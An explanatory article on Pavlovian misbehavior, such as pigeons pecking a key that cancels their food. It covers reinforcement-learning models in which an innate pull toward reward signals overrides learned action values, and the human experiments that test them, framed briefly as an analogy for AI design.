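# Pavlovian misbehavior as an analogy for innate drives overriding learned goals in AI

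## Animals that act against their own rewards

Pavlovian misbehavior occurs when an animal's inborn reaction to a signal of reward makes it lose the reward. In the standard example, a hungry pigeon stands in a chamber with a small disc, called a key, on the wall. The key lights up for a few seconds and then a feeder offers grain, but a single peck at the lit key cancels the grain for that trial. The bird could eat every time by leaving the key alone, yet in the best-known experiments most birds pecked it. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) explained this in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* using reinforcement learning, the mathematics engineers use to build AI systems that learn from reward. Their model is relevant to AI because it works through a case in which a built-in reaction overrides a learned objective, and a machine designed with both might behave in the same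 way.

### Pavlovian and instrumental conditioning

Psychologists distinguish Pavlovian conditioning from instrumental conditioning, also called operant conditioning, by whether the outcome depends on what the animal does. In Pavlovian conditioning, the outcome follows a signal regardless of the animal's behavior. For example, a dog gets meat after a bell rings whether or not it salivates at the bell. In instrumental conditioning, a rat might get a food pellet only if it presses a lever.

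An animal in a Pavlovian procedure learns a prediction, which an observer can see only through the reactions that accompany it, such as a dog's salivation. These reactions, called Pavlovian responses, are innate rather than learned through reward, and learning determines which signals trigger them. An instrumental action, by contrast, is one that the animal performs because experience has shown that it brings reward or avoids punishment.

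The form of a Pavlovian response depends on the reward the animal expects. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) describes an experiment in which a lever slid into a rat's chamber for 15 seconds before a reward that came regardless of what the rat did. Rats that expected food licked and gnawed the lever, while those that expected pleasurable electrical stimulation of the brain mostly sniffed and pawed it.

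Pavlovian and instrumental learning happen together outside the laboratory, and usually inside it. A rat may run to a lever because running there has led to a reward, or because the lever predicts food and so attracts it. Lewon and Domjan doubt that anyone could arrange instrumental learning without Pavlovian learning, since every action takes place among particular sights and sounds, which also come to predict the reward. Experimenters can arrange Pavlovian learning without instrumental learning, however, and the pigeon experiments depend on this.

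Reinforcement learning puts these ideas into numbers. The learner, or agent, takes an action in a given situation and receives a numerical reward, say 1 for grain and 0 for no grain. The agent keeps an estimate of how much reward to expect, and after each trial it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it received. The gap between the estimate and the reward is the prediction error, and the fraction of the gap closed each time is the learning rate. An agent that expected 0.5, received 1 and has a learning rate of 0.2 will expect 0.6 next time.

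Such an agent can keep two kinds of estimate. The state value is the reward it expects in a situation, whatever it does there, and an action value is the reward it expects from taking a particular action there. Suppose every peck cancels the grain, and a pigeon pecks on three trials out of ten. Grain then comes on the other seven, so the state value of the lit key settles at around 0.7. The action value of holding back is 1, and the action value of pecking is 0.

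An agent that chose actions by their values would soon stop pecking almost entirely. The standard theory treats pecking like any other action, and a programmer could swap the labels "peck" and "hold back" without changing anything. Dayan and colleagues point out that the theory therefore doesn't explain why a bird that merely expects food starts to peck, or why it pecks even when another action earns more.

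### From autoshaping to negative automaintenance

B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who founded the study of operant behavior, thought that Pavlovian conditioning mostly concerned glands and internal organs. He and his associates used the rat's lever press and the pigeon's key peck as their two model instrumental actions. Researchers usually had to teach the peck by shaping, or rewarding the bird for movements increasingly close to a peck.

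In 1968 Brown and Jenkins tried to get pigeons to peck a key without shaping the behavior by hand. They lit the key and then delivered grain below it, whether or not the bird had pecked. Lewon and Domjan report that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the key at some point in two sessions of 80 trials, and most of them first did so between trials 20 and 40. This procedure, called autoshaping, produces reliable pecking faster than feeding the birds only when they peck.

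Some of the pecking could still be instrumental learning by accident. If a bird happens to peck just before the grain arrives, the grain might reward the peck even though it would have come anyway. Accidental reward cannot explain a bird's first peck, which comes before any such coincidence, and Brown and Jenkins found no reliable pecking in birds that received the grain before the light or at unrelated times. But it could explain the hundreds of pecks that follow. To rule it out, an experimenter has to make sure that food never follows a peck.

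Sheffield had already tested dogs by withholding food on any trial in which they salivated at the signal. One dog, Vicki, kept salivating through 800 trials under this rule. Williams and Williams (1969), in *Auto-maintenance in the pigeon*, applied the method to key pecking in four experiments. In the first, a key lit up for six seconds and grain followed, but a peck immediately turned off the light and cancelled the grain. For ten birds, this rule applied from their first pairing of light and food, so their pecks at the lit key never earned anything. All ten still began to peck, and nine kept pecking. Other birds had first been trained with grain following their pecks. When the rule changed, they pecked only slightly less and continued for more than 1,000 trials. Negative automaintenance is continued pecking at a light that predicts food, even though each peck cancels the food.

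The birds lost very different amounts of food. A peck cancelled the grain for that trial, so the share of trials with a peck is also the share of food lost. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, report that some pigeons under this rule learned to leave the key alone and got as much grain as they could, while most of the birds that Williams and Williams tested kept pecking and lost a significant amount. But a comparison that the psychologist Barry Schwartz made three years after Williams and Williams's study implies that 10 of the 13 birds under the rule pecked on fewer than 47% of trials, so the typical bird still got grain on more than half of its trials.

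In their second experiment, Williams and Williams tested two simpler explanations: that the birds were carrying over a response from a similar stimulus, and that they were reacting to the change in the light rather than to the food it predicted. They concluded from the series that pairing light with food was enough to start and sustain the pecking, without any deliberate or accidental reward for pecking.

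The third experiment by Williams and Williams gives the best evidence of what the birds had learned. It added another key, and pecking this one neither cancelled the grain nor produced it. Birds that could not stop pecking moved their pecks to the harmless key and so got their grain. When the experimenters reversed the roles of the two keys without signalling the change, the birds switched again. Pigeons that had failed to notice the penalty would have had no reason to switch, so their experience of it evidently governed where they pecked, even though it did not stop them from pecking. A fourth experiment added a key that stayed lit all the time. In the computer model that Lesaint and colleagues later used to reproduce the results, such a light loses some of its attraction because it is also on between trials, when no food comes.

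### What the birds know about the penalty

The birds' switch between keys has another possible explanation. If pecking a key cancels the grain, a bird that pecks it will see grain follow that key less often. The bird might therefore be following the better predictor of food without having learned anything about its own pecks. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, ruled this out. They gave eight pigeons a red key on which pecks cancelled the grain and a white key on which pecks made no difference. They matched how often grain followed the white key to how often each bird obtained it on red trials, so that both colors predicted food equally well. All eight birds pecked substantially more at white. They also preferred white on occasional trials with both keys lit, and their behavior shifted when the experimenters exchanged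 the colors. Pigeons are therefore sensitive to the penalty, but not enough to stop pecking altogether.

Part of the reason may be the kind of peck involved. In another paper of the same year, *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, Schwartz and Williams measured how long pecks lasted and found that rewarding long pecks changed how often they occurred, but rewarding brief pecks did not. A bird's first pecks were brief under every procedure, and so were the pecks that persisted under the penalty. Schwartz and Williams proposed that brief pecks are part of how pigeons normally feed and that the arrival of food increases them directly, regardless of what the bird gains or loses by pecking.

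If pigeons peck a key because it signals food, they should not peck the same way at a key that signals something else, even when pecking would help them. Schwartz tested this in *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973). One key color came before food and another before an electric shock, and a peck prevented whichever was due. The pigeons pecked on food trials, which prevented the food, but did not peck on shock trials, so they received the shock. Reward and punishment alone would have favored the opposite behavior on both colors.

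*The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking* (Schwartz, 1972) removed another possible reward for pecking, the darkness when the key light went off. In the original procedure, a peck turned off the light, and on trials without a peck the light went off just as the grain arrived, so darkness might have become a small reward in itself. Schwartz kept the key lit while four untrained pigeons ate, so that darkness now came at the end of a meal. For two of the birds, he also left the light on for its full six seconds after a peck, so that pecking had no effect on it. Those two pecked on 66% and 65% of trials. The other two, whose pecks still turned off the light, pecked on 50% and 47%.

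### Other animals

Experimenters have found negative automaintenance in rats and rabbits as well as pigeons. Two other cases show Pavlovian misbehavior in settings that look less contrived than an experiment in which pecking a key cancels the food.

In 1961 Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for commercial shows, described their training failures in *The misbehavior of organisms*, a play on the title of Skinner's book *The Behavior of Organisms*. Some of their animals had learned to drop an object into a chute in exchange for food. They did this well at first, but practice oddly made them worse, until they kept the object clenched in their paws and could not let go. A Pavlovian response would explain this. Each successful exchange would strengthen the object as a predictor of food, and animals have inborn responses to such predictors that do not include letting go of them.

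In 1986, Hershberger put chicks in what he called a looking-glass environment, where a chick could reach its food only by running away from it. The chicks could not learn to do this, though they run towards food easily. They failed because the sight of food made them approach it when the task required them to retreat.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) had already grouped the Brelands' "instinctive drift" with autoshaping and automaintenance as anomalies for theories of learning. They proposed an explanation modeled on natural selection, in which one set of principles generates an animal's behavior in a situation before any reward has come, and reward then eliminates some of that behavior. On this view, a trainer cannot count on reward to produce whatever behavior the trainer wants in every setting, because the situation already prompts other behaviors, some of them very persistent. According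 to Dayan and colleagues, in many of these cases an action that would make good sense in the wild, such as approaching food or holding on to it, interferes with the action the experimenter has chosen to reward.

### How strong is the effect?

Researchers dispute the size of the effect in pigeons. Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006) reported in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* that the penalty does suppress pecking. They put twelve pigeons under it for 17 to 27 sessions. Beforehand, some birds had received a short course of ordinary autoshaping (14 to 16 sessions), some a very long one (168 to 237 sessions), and some a few sessions in which pecking earned them food. In every group the penalty nearly eliminated pecking. The average fell to 1.3 pecks per minute, and the rates were leveling off close to those of birds with no particular reason to peck.

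In the original procedure, Williams and Williams turned off the light as soon as the bird pecked, which allowed one peck per trial. Sanabria and colleagues left it on for a fixed period and gave food only if the bird had not touched the key during that time. A bird could therefore peck many times in one trial, and the two studies report their results on different scales. If the 1.3 pecks per minute refer to time with the light on, a six-second light would receive roughly one peck in every eight trials, so a bird would lose at most about an eighth of its food, compared with about half or more for Schwartz's birds.

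It is hard to attribute the whole gap to the light. The two birds whose key Schwartz left lit after a peck were the most persistent of his four, but he also kept the light on during the meal, and he suspected that this strengthened the pecking. Earlier training doesn't settle the matter either, since Williams and Williams also moved some birds from rewarded pecking to the penalty and saw only a slight drop. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the two laboratories may simply have had different kinds of birds, which is plausible with only a dozen or so pigeons on each side.

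The safest finding seems to be that pigeons acquire the peck under a rule that never rewards it. All ten birds that Williams and Williams started under the penalty did so. Sanabria and colleagues did not test this, because all their birds had been through other training first. How long the pecking lasts, and how much food the birds lose by it, vary too much between birds and laboratories for any single figure to describe pigeons in general. The model of Dayan and colleagues treats the strength of the innate pull as an adjustable number, so it can fit either result, and neither is a strong test of it.

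## How the 2006 model produces the wrong action

Dayan and colleagues' model is an ordinary reinforcement learner with one added term. The ordinary part correctly learns that holding back earns grain and pecking does not. The added term makes pecking more attractive the more grain the agent expects. An agent can therefore know what each action earns and still keep choosing the worse one.

### What the agent learns

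On each trial the agent sees the lit key and either withholds its peck (N, for "no go") or pecks (G, for "go"). The reward r is always 1 for N and 0 for G. The agent keeps three estimates, which all start at 0:

- after every trial, v becomes v + η(r − v)
- after a trial on which it withheld, qN becomes qN + η(r − qN)
- after a trial on which it pecked, qG becomes qG + η(r − qG)

Here v is the state value of the lit key, qN and qG are the action values of withholding and pecking, and η is the learning rate. With practice, qN climbs towards 1, qG stays at 0, and v settles near the share of trials on which the agent withholds.

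To choose, the agent compares the advantages of the two actions, qN − v and qG − v, by a rule called softmax. It multiplies each advantage by a number µ (mu), raises e to that power, and picks each action with a probability proportional to the result. With two actions, the rule simplifies to:

p(withhold) = σ(µ(qN − qG))

The symbol σ (sigma) is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number x into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers approach 100%, and large negative numbers approach 0%. The steepness µ sets how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. At µ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at µ = 3 an agent that has finished learning withholds on about 95% of trials.

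The state value cancels out of this formula because the agent subtracts it from both action values. The expectation of food therefore does not affect whether an ordinary learner pecks.

### The bonus for pecking

Dayan and colleagues label pecking as the Pavlovian action and let the state value count in its favor. The Pavlovian weight ω (omega), a number from 0 to 1, sets how much. The agent scales both learned advantages by (1 − ω) and adds a bonus of ωv to pecking alone:

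- withhold: (1 − ω)(qN − v)
- peck: (1 − ω)(qG − v) + ωv

Putting these into the softmax rule gives the central equation of the model:

p(withhold) = σ(µ((1 − ω)(qN − qG) − ωv))

The term (1 − ω)(qN − qG) is the learned preference for withholding, and ωv is the innate pull towards the key. The agent is an ordinary learner at ω = 0, while at ω = 1 what it has learned about its actions has no effect on its choice.

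For example, with ω = 0.8, µ = 5 and η = 0.2, the agent starts with a 50% chance of withholding. If it withholds on the first trial and gets the grain, v and qN both rise to 0.2. The learned preference for withholding is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, but the pull toward pecking is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the chance of withholding falls to 35% even though withholding was just rewarded. If the agent pecks next and loses the grain, v drops to 0.16 and the chance of withholding rises to 39%. With ω = 0.2, the same first success would have raised the chance of withholding to 65%.

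The equation also covers ordinary autoshaping, in which grain comes whatever the bird does. Both action values rise to 1 and cancel out, so only the Pavlovian pull affects the choice. With v = 1 and µ = 5, the agent pecks on 73% of trials at ω = 0.2 and on 98% at ω = 0.8. This explains how a bird can start to peck merely because it expects food. The model doesn't explain the delay before most birds' first peck, since an agent with two options and no initial preference pecks half the time from the outset.

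### Where the pecking settles

Once the agent has finished learning under the penalty, qN is 1 and qG is 0. It gets grain only when it withholds, so v equals the probability of withholding. The central equation then becomes:

v = σ(µ(1 − ω − ωv))

The right side falls as v rises, so only one value of v can satisfy the equation for a given µ and ω. The figures below come from solving it with µ = 5.

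| Pavlovian weight ω | Trials with food | Trials lost to pecking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 5% |
| 2/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 62% |
| 1 | 24% | 76% |

Dayan and colleagues describe the middle three results as near 1, one half and near 0.4. They give the simulation's learning rate, η, as 0.1 in the text and 0.2 in a caption. The discrepancy affects how fast the agent settles and how much it fluctuates, but not the equilibrium, because η does not appear in the equation.

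The agent settles at these levels because of a feedback loop. Success raises v, which strengthens the pull to peck, and failure does the reverse. At ω = 0.8, an agent that expected food on every trial would withhold only 5% of the time, so its expectation would soon fall. An agent that expected no food would withhold 73% of the time, so its expectation would rise. The agent therefore settles at withholding 38% of the time. More practice does not help, because the action values are already correct. The later pigeon model by Lesaint and colleagues has a similar loop, which produces irregular runs of pecking and restraint rather than a strict alternation.

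At ω = 2/3 the agent gets food on exactly half the trials, whatever the value of µ, because the learned preference (1 − ω) and the pull ωv (2/3 × 1/2) are both 1/3 and cancel out. Above this weight the agent does worse than chance, and raising µ, which makes its choices more decisive, lowers the share of trials with food further. At ω = 0.8, that share falls towards 25% as µ increases without limit. Below ω = 1/2, a very high µ brings food on nearly every trial.

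One can also solve the equation for a bird's Pavlovian weight, ω, using how often it pecks. With µ = 5, ω would be about 0.85 for a bird that pecks on 66% of trials, as the most persistent one in Schwartz's study did, and about 0.33 for a bird that pecks on one trial in eight. But with µ = 10, the second bird's ω would be 0.43, so an experimenter generally cannot infer the strength of the innate pull from the pecking rate alone.

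The bonus does harm only when it favors the wrong action. If grain came only after a peck, the same agent with ω = 0.8 would peck and eat on 99% of trials. When training animals, experimenters often rely on such Pavlovian responses to get them to engage with a lever or key.

### Tests of the added term

The clearest evidence that a model of human choice also needs such a term comes from *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues, 2012). In the study, 47 adults saw four abstract images. For each image, they had to discover whether to press a button or hold back, and whether they could win or lose £1. The correct choice brought the better outcome 80% of the time. Participants found pressing easier to learn than holding back when they could win money, but harder when they had to avoid losing it.

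Of the six models that Guitart-Masip and colleagues compared, the best added a fraction π of the image's learned value to the tendency to press. This value is negative when a loss threatens, so it then discourages pressing. Alternatives with a fixed preference for pressing or separate sensitivities to reward and punishment explained the choices less well. A later review, *Action versus valence in decision making* (Guitart-Masip, Duzel and colleagues, 2014), reports that some participants did much worse than chance when they had to hold back to win. The pigeon model also does worse than chance once ω exceeds 2/3.

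*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that the human model does not scale down the learned values by (1 − ω). The paper's own model keeps the scaling and applies the 2006 equations to withdrawal from pain. While the weight stays constant, the difference is mostly notational. An agent with ω = 0.8 behaves exactly like one with π = 4 and a steepness one fifth as large. The two versions behave differently if the weight changes during learning, because in the 2006 version a lower ω also makes the agent choose more sharply between its learned values.

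The model has more trouble with the experiments that use several keys. Lesaint and colleagues object that it reproduces only the first experiment of Williams and Williams, because the modeler has to decide in advance which action is Pavlovian. A second key adds a second kind of peck, and the model does not specify what bonus that peck should get. Giving both pecks the same bonus would reproduce the birds' switch to the harmless key, since pecking that key has the higher learned value. But it would also make the agent prefer a harmless key that stays lit all the time to one on which pecks cancel the grain, and the pigeons did the opposite. This problem arises because v is a single value for the whole situation. The model of Lesaint and colleagues attaches a separate value to each object, so one light can attract more pecks than another.

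### Food, a fence and a light

Dayan and colleagues simulated a maze of 8 by 12 squares with an n-shaped fence to study the pull over a series of moves. Food worth 1 unit lies just inside the fence. The agent moves one square at a time in any of four directions, and stays where it is if it runs into the fence or the edge. Each step needed to reach the food multiplies its value by 0.9, so food T steps away is worth 0.9^T, and short routes are best.

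The agent again chooses by softmax, but with µ = 40, because the values of neighboring squares are close together. When the agent is ten steps from the food, a step in the right direction has a value of 0.9^10, or 0.35. A step in the wrong direction adds two moves and has a value of 0.9^12, or 0.28. With µ = 5 the agent would be only 1.4 times as likely to take the right step as the wrong one, while with µ = 40 it is 14 times as likely.

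A light that the agent associates with food then comes on elsewhere in the maze, visible from every square. The model calculates a second set of advantages, for approaching the light, and blends the two sets, giving the light a weight of ω and the food a weight of 1 − ω. The agent heads for the food from almost everywhere when ω is small, and for the light when ω is large. At intermediate values, the outcome depends on where the agent starts, and its route to the food may bend towards the light without reaching it.

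The starting point matters because each goal pulls harder the closer it is. The values of a right and a wrong step differ by 0.15 two steps from a goal, but by only 0.07 ten steps away. By this arithmetic, if the food and the light lie in opposite directions, the light has the stronger pull on a square two steps from the light and ten from the food once ω passes about 0.3. If the distances are reversed, ω has to pass about 0.7 before the light's pull is stronger.

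The 2006 paper gives the probability, for every starting square, that the agent would reach the light before the food. The region where this is likely is called the light's "event horizon", a term from the physics of black holes. As ω increases, the region grows until the agent is likely to reach the light first from almost anywhere in the maze. According to the paper, the agent would probably go on to the food after visiting the light, so the detour would only delay its meal.

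Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the model considerably. The agent does no learning in the maze and knows from the start how to reach both the food and the light. They arbitrarily gave the light the same nominal value as the food, so the exact weight at which the routes turn around has no meaning for real animals. The grid also reduces the conflict, because a single step sometimes brings the agent closer to both goals.

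A more important simplification is that the model's pull towards the light takes account of the fence. The 2006 paper uses the best route to the light as a convenient stand-in for moving straight at it, and cites Wolfgang Köhler's observations of dogs as a reason to doubt that real animals account for obstacles this well when they approach something. Köhler put food on the far side of a bent fence. Dogs released far from the food ran around the fence and ate, but those released close to the food ran straight at it and failed to reach it. An innate pull that ignores obstacles could do more damage than the simulation suggests, since it could hold an agent against a fence as well as draw it off course.

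### The same goal, different actions

Köhler's dogs were after the food whether they ran around the fence or into it. Dayan and colleagues' central claim is that Pavlovian and instrumental control can direct different actions at the same goal. The Pavlovian actions are few and rigid, mostly approach and withdrawal. The equations for the pigeon reflect the shared goal, since the same grain trains v, qN and qG.

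Economists and psychologists have often explained failures of self-control as a conflict between goals. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, in *Animal Spirits*, divide the mind into a deliberative system, which takes a broad view of a person's goals, and an affective system of emotions and drives. As Dayan and colleagues describe this account, the affective system has only short-term goals, and a person uses willpower to overrule it. The 2006 model can produce behavior that looks just as short-sighted without this difference in goals. An animal that approaches whatever food it can see will often give up a larger reward for a nearer one, even if it values both correctly.

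The model shows that shared goals are compatible with misbehavior, but it cannot show that animals work this way, because the shared goal is one of its assumptions. Better evidence comes from experiments on conditioned reinforcement, in which a signal for reward becomes rewarding. Animals will learn to press a lever that turns on a light previously paired with food, even if no food comes during the lever training. Instrumental control therefore also attaches value to the light, and it leads the animal to turn the light on. Once the light is on, Pavlovian control leads the animal to approach it.

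The authors accept that Pavlovian responses cannot explain every short-sighted choice, because people also discount the future steeply in purely cognitive tasks, where there is nothing to approach. They also allow an exception to the shared goal. A Pavlovian value may fail to keep up with the animal's current needs, so that it approaches something that no longer serves its goals. Their example is a person on the way to work who stops at a bakery for a cream bun, or chooses the whole route because it passes the bakery.

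How often this happens depends on how quickly Pavlovian values follow changes in need. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) discusses an experiment in which the value changed immediately. Rats learned to keep away from a lever that signaled a squirt of disgustingly salty water. The experimenters then used drugs to give the rats an appetite for salt that they had never had before. The first time the lever reappeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, before they had tasted the salt again. The v of the 2006 model could not have changed so fast, because it changes only after new outcomes. In other experiments, though, the old value persisted. After long training, a signal for food sometimes kept animals working for food that the experimenters had since made worthless to them.

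## What strengthens or restrains the innate pull

Nothing in the equations of the 2006 model determines the Pavlovian weight ω. Dayan and colleagues suggest that it is normally fairly high, because evolution has refined responses such as approaching signs of food, and these usually serve an animal well. They also expect an animal to adjust the weight, to the extent it can, as it learns how well such responses work in its surroundings.

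### The discipline of the will

Some form of control could also lower ω when an innate response gets in the way. Dayan and colleagues connect this to the will, which the psychiatrist George Ainslie describes as the faculty that stops short-term preferences from overriding long-term ones. An innate response takes little computation because it needs only an expectation of reward. Planning takes more effort but can avoid misbehavior. When planning wins, it looks as if something has suppressed the innate response from above, which is roughly what Ainslie means by the will. The 2006 paper doesn't model this process, so it gives no way to predict when the will succeeds.

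Habits are probably more exposed to the innate pull than planning is. Planning, or goal-directed control, uses a model of the world to predict the consequences of actions. A pigeon that planned would foresee that pecking leads to no grain, which should make the peck easier to rule out. Habitual control relies on a stored value for each action, without foresight, and the Pavlovian bonus competes directly with those values.

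This could explain why the Brelands' animals performed well at first and then got worse. Three of the four authors had already proposed that planning guides behavior early in training, because it makes better use of limited experience, and that habits take over later. The animals would then start to misbehave as habits replaced planning. The paper suggests testing this by damaging the brain areas behind each kind of control, but reports no such experiment. The pigeon equations alone do not reproduce the Brelands' pattern, because an agent with a high ω never performs well at first.

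### Impatience

Ainslie traces failures of self-control to the way people discount delayed rewards. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward of size A after a delay of D days is worth A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. With k = 1, €50 today is worth 50 and €80 tomorrow is worth 40, so a person takes the €50. If both payments are ten days further away, they are worth about 4.5 and 6.7, and the same person prefers to wait for the €80. The preference reverses as the smaller reward gets close, and sticking to the original plan then takes willpower.

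Loewenstein and O'Donoghue get a similar pattern from a model in which a deliberative system weighs the benefit of overruling an affective system against the effort of using willpower. If the deliberative system doesn't account for the effort of using willpower in the future, the person discounts distant rewards hyperbolically.

Dayan and colleagues trace some impatience to innate approach behavior. In their view, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's affective and deliberative systems roughly correspond to Pavlovian and instrumental control, respectively. But they point out that instrumental control also includes habits, which involve no deliberation.

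*Pavlovian impatience* (Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues, 2024) tested the link between impatience and innate approach in 184 people. Each participant first made choices that revealed which immediate payment they valued as much as €28 in 120 days, about €13 on average. They then had to learn whether to press a key or hold back for each of four pictured gems. Two gems offered the immediate payment for a correct response, and the other two offered the delayed €28. Participants pressed on 60% of trials with the immediate payment and 52% of trials with the delayed one. Discounting cannot easily explain the difference, because the experimenters had matched the two payments in value for each person.

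But the effect was small, and some participants showed the opposite. Immediate payments did not make people press faster, and an earlier experiment by the same group, with a different design, found no effect of delay. The best evidence of a link to everyday impatience is that participants who discounted the €28 more steeply also showed a stronger bias on trials where they had to hold back.

### A fixed weight for each bird

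Lesaint and colleagues treat the strength of the innate pull as a trait of the individual. Their model combines a planner, which learns that pecking cancels the grain, with a Pavlovian system that attaches values to features of the scene, such as the key light and the food tray. The Pavlovian system draws the bird towards valuable features, and a fixed weight sets how strongly. The idea came from experiments in which a lever signaled food to rats. Some rats, called sign-trackers, went to the lever, while others, called goal-trackers, went to where the food would arrive.

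The simulated pigeons lost almost half their food when the weight was 0.9, much like most of the birds Williams and Williams tested. When the weight was 0.2, they soon stopped pecking, as Sanabria and colleagues' birds did. One of Williams and Williams's birds also fits the lower weight, since it got more than 90% of the available food.

This shows that differences between birds could explain the conflicting results, but not that they do. Lesaint and colleagues chose the settings by hand to match the general shape of the published results and had no independent measure of any bird's weight. Their explanation is plausible because the proportion of sign-trackers among rats varies by supplier. It also leads to a testable prediction. In the model, the food tray loses some of its attraction because the bird can see it between trials, when no food comes. Hiding the tray between trials should therefore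 make it more attractive when the key lights up, and so reduce pecking.

The simulated birds with a weight of 0.9 kept pecking even though their planner had correctly learned the penalty. Planning gives little protection if the plan is one term in a weighted sum and the innate response has more weight. Planning can help in the way Dayan and colleagues expect only if it can veto the innate response or lower its weight. Lesaint and colleagues note that a learner with stored values in place of the planner would have produced similar results, so the pigeon data can't show whether planning does this.

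### Control over the outcome

*Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Dorfman and Gershman, 2019) proposes that the weight given to the Pavlovian system depends on how much control a person seems to have over rewards. In this account, the Pavlovian system predicts reward from the cue alone, while the instrumental system predicts it from the cue and the action together. The instrumental system can learn more, but it can also mistake chance for a real effect. Someone who wins after pressing a button once, then doesn't win after holding back once, might conclude that pressing works, even if both actions win half the time. Relying on the simpler Pavlovian prediction is safer until there is enough evidence that actions matter.

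In this model, the Pavlovian weight is the probability that actions make no difference, given the outcomes so far. The model calculates this with Bayes' rule, which favors the simpler prediction unless the more complex one fits the outcomes sufficiently better. The weight falls towards zero with enough experience of rewards that depend on actions.

Dorfman and Gershman tested this in two online experiments. People saw colored shapes and decided whether to press the space bar. For one shape, pressing won a small amount of money 75% of the time, and for another, holding back did. A third shape, the decoy, set the level of control. Pressing for it won 80% of the time in the high-control condition and 50% of the time in the low-control condition. The experimenters measured Pavlovian influence by the "go bias", the difference in accuracy between the shape that required pressing and the one that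 required holding back.

The go bias was larger under low control in both experiments, one with 185 people who each did a single condition and the other with 129 people who did both. The effects were small, at 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations. A general habit of pressing would have made the bias larger under high control, since the decoy there rewarded pressing more often. The model with a changing weight also explained the choices better than one with a fixed weight for each person, and the probability that it was the more common of the two in the population was above 99%. The go bias shrank with practice, as the changing-weight model predicted.

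These experiments involved only rewards, and Dorfman and Gershman excluded about 30% of the people they recruited for inaccurate responses. Another group found that people learned faster from a reward that followed pressing than from one that followed holding back. Dorfman and Gershman acknowledge that their model leaves out this bias in learning itself.

In *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh (2021) looked for signs of the changing weight in brain recordings from two earlier studies, in which participants tried to avoid punishments as well as win rewards. The model with a changing weight again fit best, though less decisively, with a probability above 70%. In one study, a brain rhythm called theta was weaker over the front of the head when the model's Pavlovian weight was high. Earlier research had linked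 this rhythm to overriding Pavlovian responses, so it may reflect the kind of control that Dayan and colleagues compare to the will.

The other study used brain scans. The inferior frontal gyrus, a region that helps to stop actions, responded more when people had to hold back than when they had to press, but only when the weight was high. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also rose with the weight. This was unexpected because most earlier research had found more activity there when people had more control. All these results are correlations, but a later experiment, which Mahajan and colleagues cite, provides some causal evidence. Electrical stimulation of another frontal region, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, changed people's Pavlovian bias when they faced punishment.

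### Uncertainty and pain

Mahajan and colleagues tie the weight to surprise. In their model of withdrawal from pain, the agent learns how much pain to expect in each situation, and this expectation makes withdrawing more attractive. The agent also keeps a running average, Ω (capital omega), of the size of its prediction errors, whether these are good or bad surprises. It then sets the weight by a simple rule:

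ω = min(κΩ, 1)

Here κ (kappa) is a scaling constant. Frequent surprises make the agent cautious, and it relies more on its learned action values as its surroundings become predictable.

The first experiments tested this in simulated mazes. In the main maze, the agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal worth 1, and some squares on the way caused pain worth −0.1. One move in ten went the wrong way. Total pain over 1,000 attempts measured safety, and the total number of steps measured efficiency.

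Raising a fixed ω from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the agent's pain but made it take more steps. At 0.9 the agent did badly on both measures, because avoiding pain kept it from the goal and each attempt continued until it got there. With the flexible weight, the agent's pain was almost as low as at 0.5, and it needed far fewer steps. The weight fell as the agent learned but settled at 0.42, because the stray moves continued to surprise the agent.

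The comparison gives the flexible weight an advantage because Mahajan and colleagues tuned its settings, κ and the rate at which Ω changes, separately for each maze, whereas the main test used only three fixed weights. They therefore claim only that some settings of the flexible weight ease the conflict between safety and efficiency.

Another simulation shows that an innate bias can also affect what an agent learns. In a T-shaped maze, a reward of 0.1 lay to the left and a reward of 1 lay to the right, beyond painful squares with a total penalty of at least 0.5. An ordinary learner chose each side about equally often. As the fixed weight on fear increased, the agent went left more often and learned less about the route to the larger reward. According to the paper, this has a benefit, because a separate memory of pain that later rewards cannot erase helps limit an agent's losses. But it also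 makes the misbehavior harder to correct, because a fearful agent, unlike the pigeon in the 2006 model, may never discover the larger reward.

Mahajan and colleagues then tested 28 people in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared and changed color, and the participant either touched it or pulled back a hand to avoid an electric shock. For two of the four colors, the correct action prevented the shock 80% of the time. For the other two, shocks came half the time whatever the participant did during the first half of the experiment, and the 80% rule applied during the second half. Participants received 89 shocks on average, compared with about 120 expected from guessing and about 66 from perfect choices.

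If people adjust the weight to their uncertainty, they should withdraw too readily in the first half and less so in the second. The raw choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant effect. The paper attributes this to noise in these measures, which cannot distinguish a Pavlovian withdrawal from a random one. Of four models of the participants' choices, the one with a flexible weight predicted them best, and it also best predicted reaction times. However, the largest improvement came from adding a general preference for touching the jellyfish, which has nothing to do with Pavlovian learning, and the second largest came from making the weight flexible.

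The case for a flexible weight in this experiment therefore depends on comparing models, and two other explanations remain open. Uncertainty only decreased during the experiment, so a weight that simply declined with practice might fit just as well. The authors say a stricter test would include colors that become less predictable. They also concede that an instrumental system more sensitive to punishment might behave similarly, without any Pavlovian system. None of their four models included this added sensitivity, so the comparison cannot rule it out. They favor the Pavlovian explanation partly because researchers know the brain circuits for learned fear well but have not reliably located a general sensitivity to punishment.

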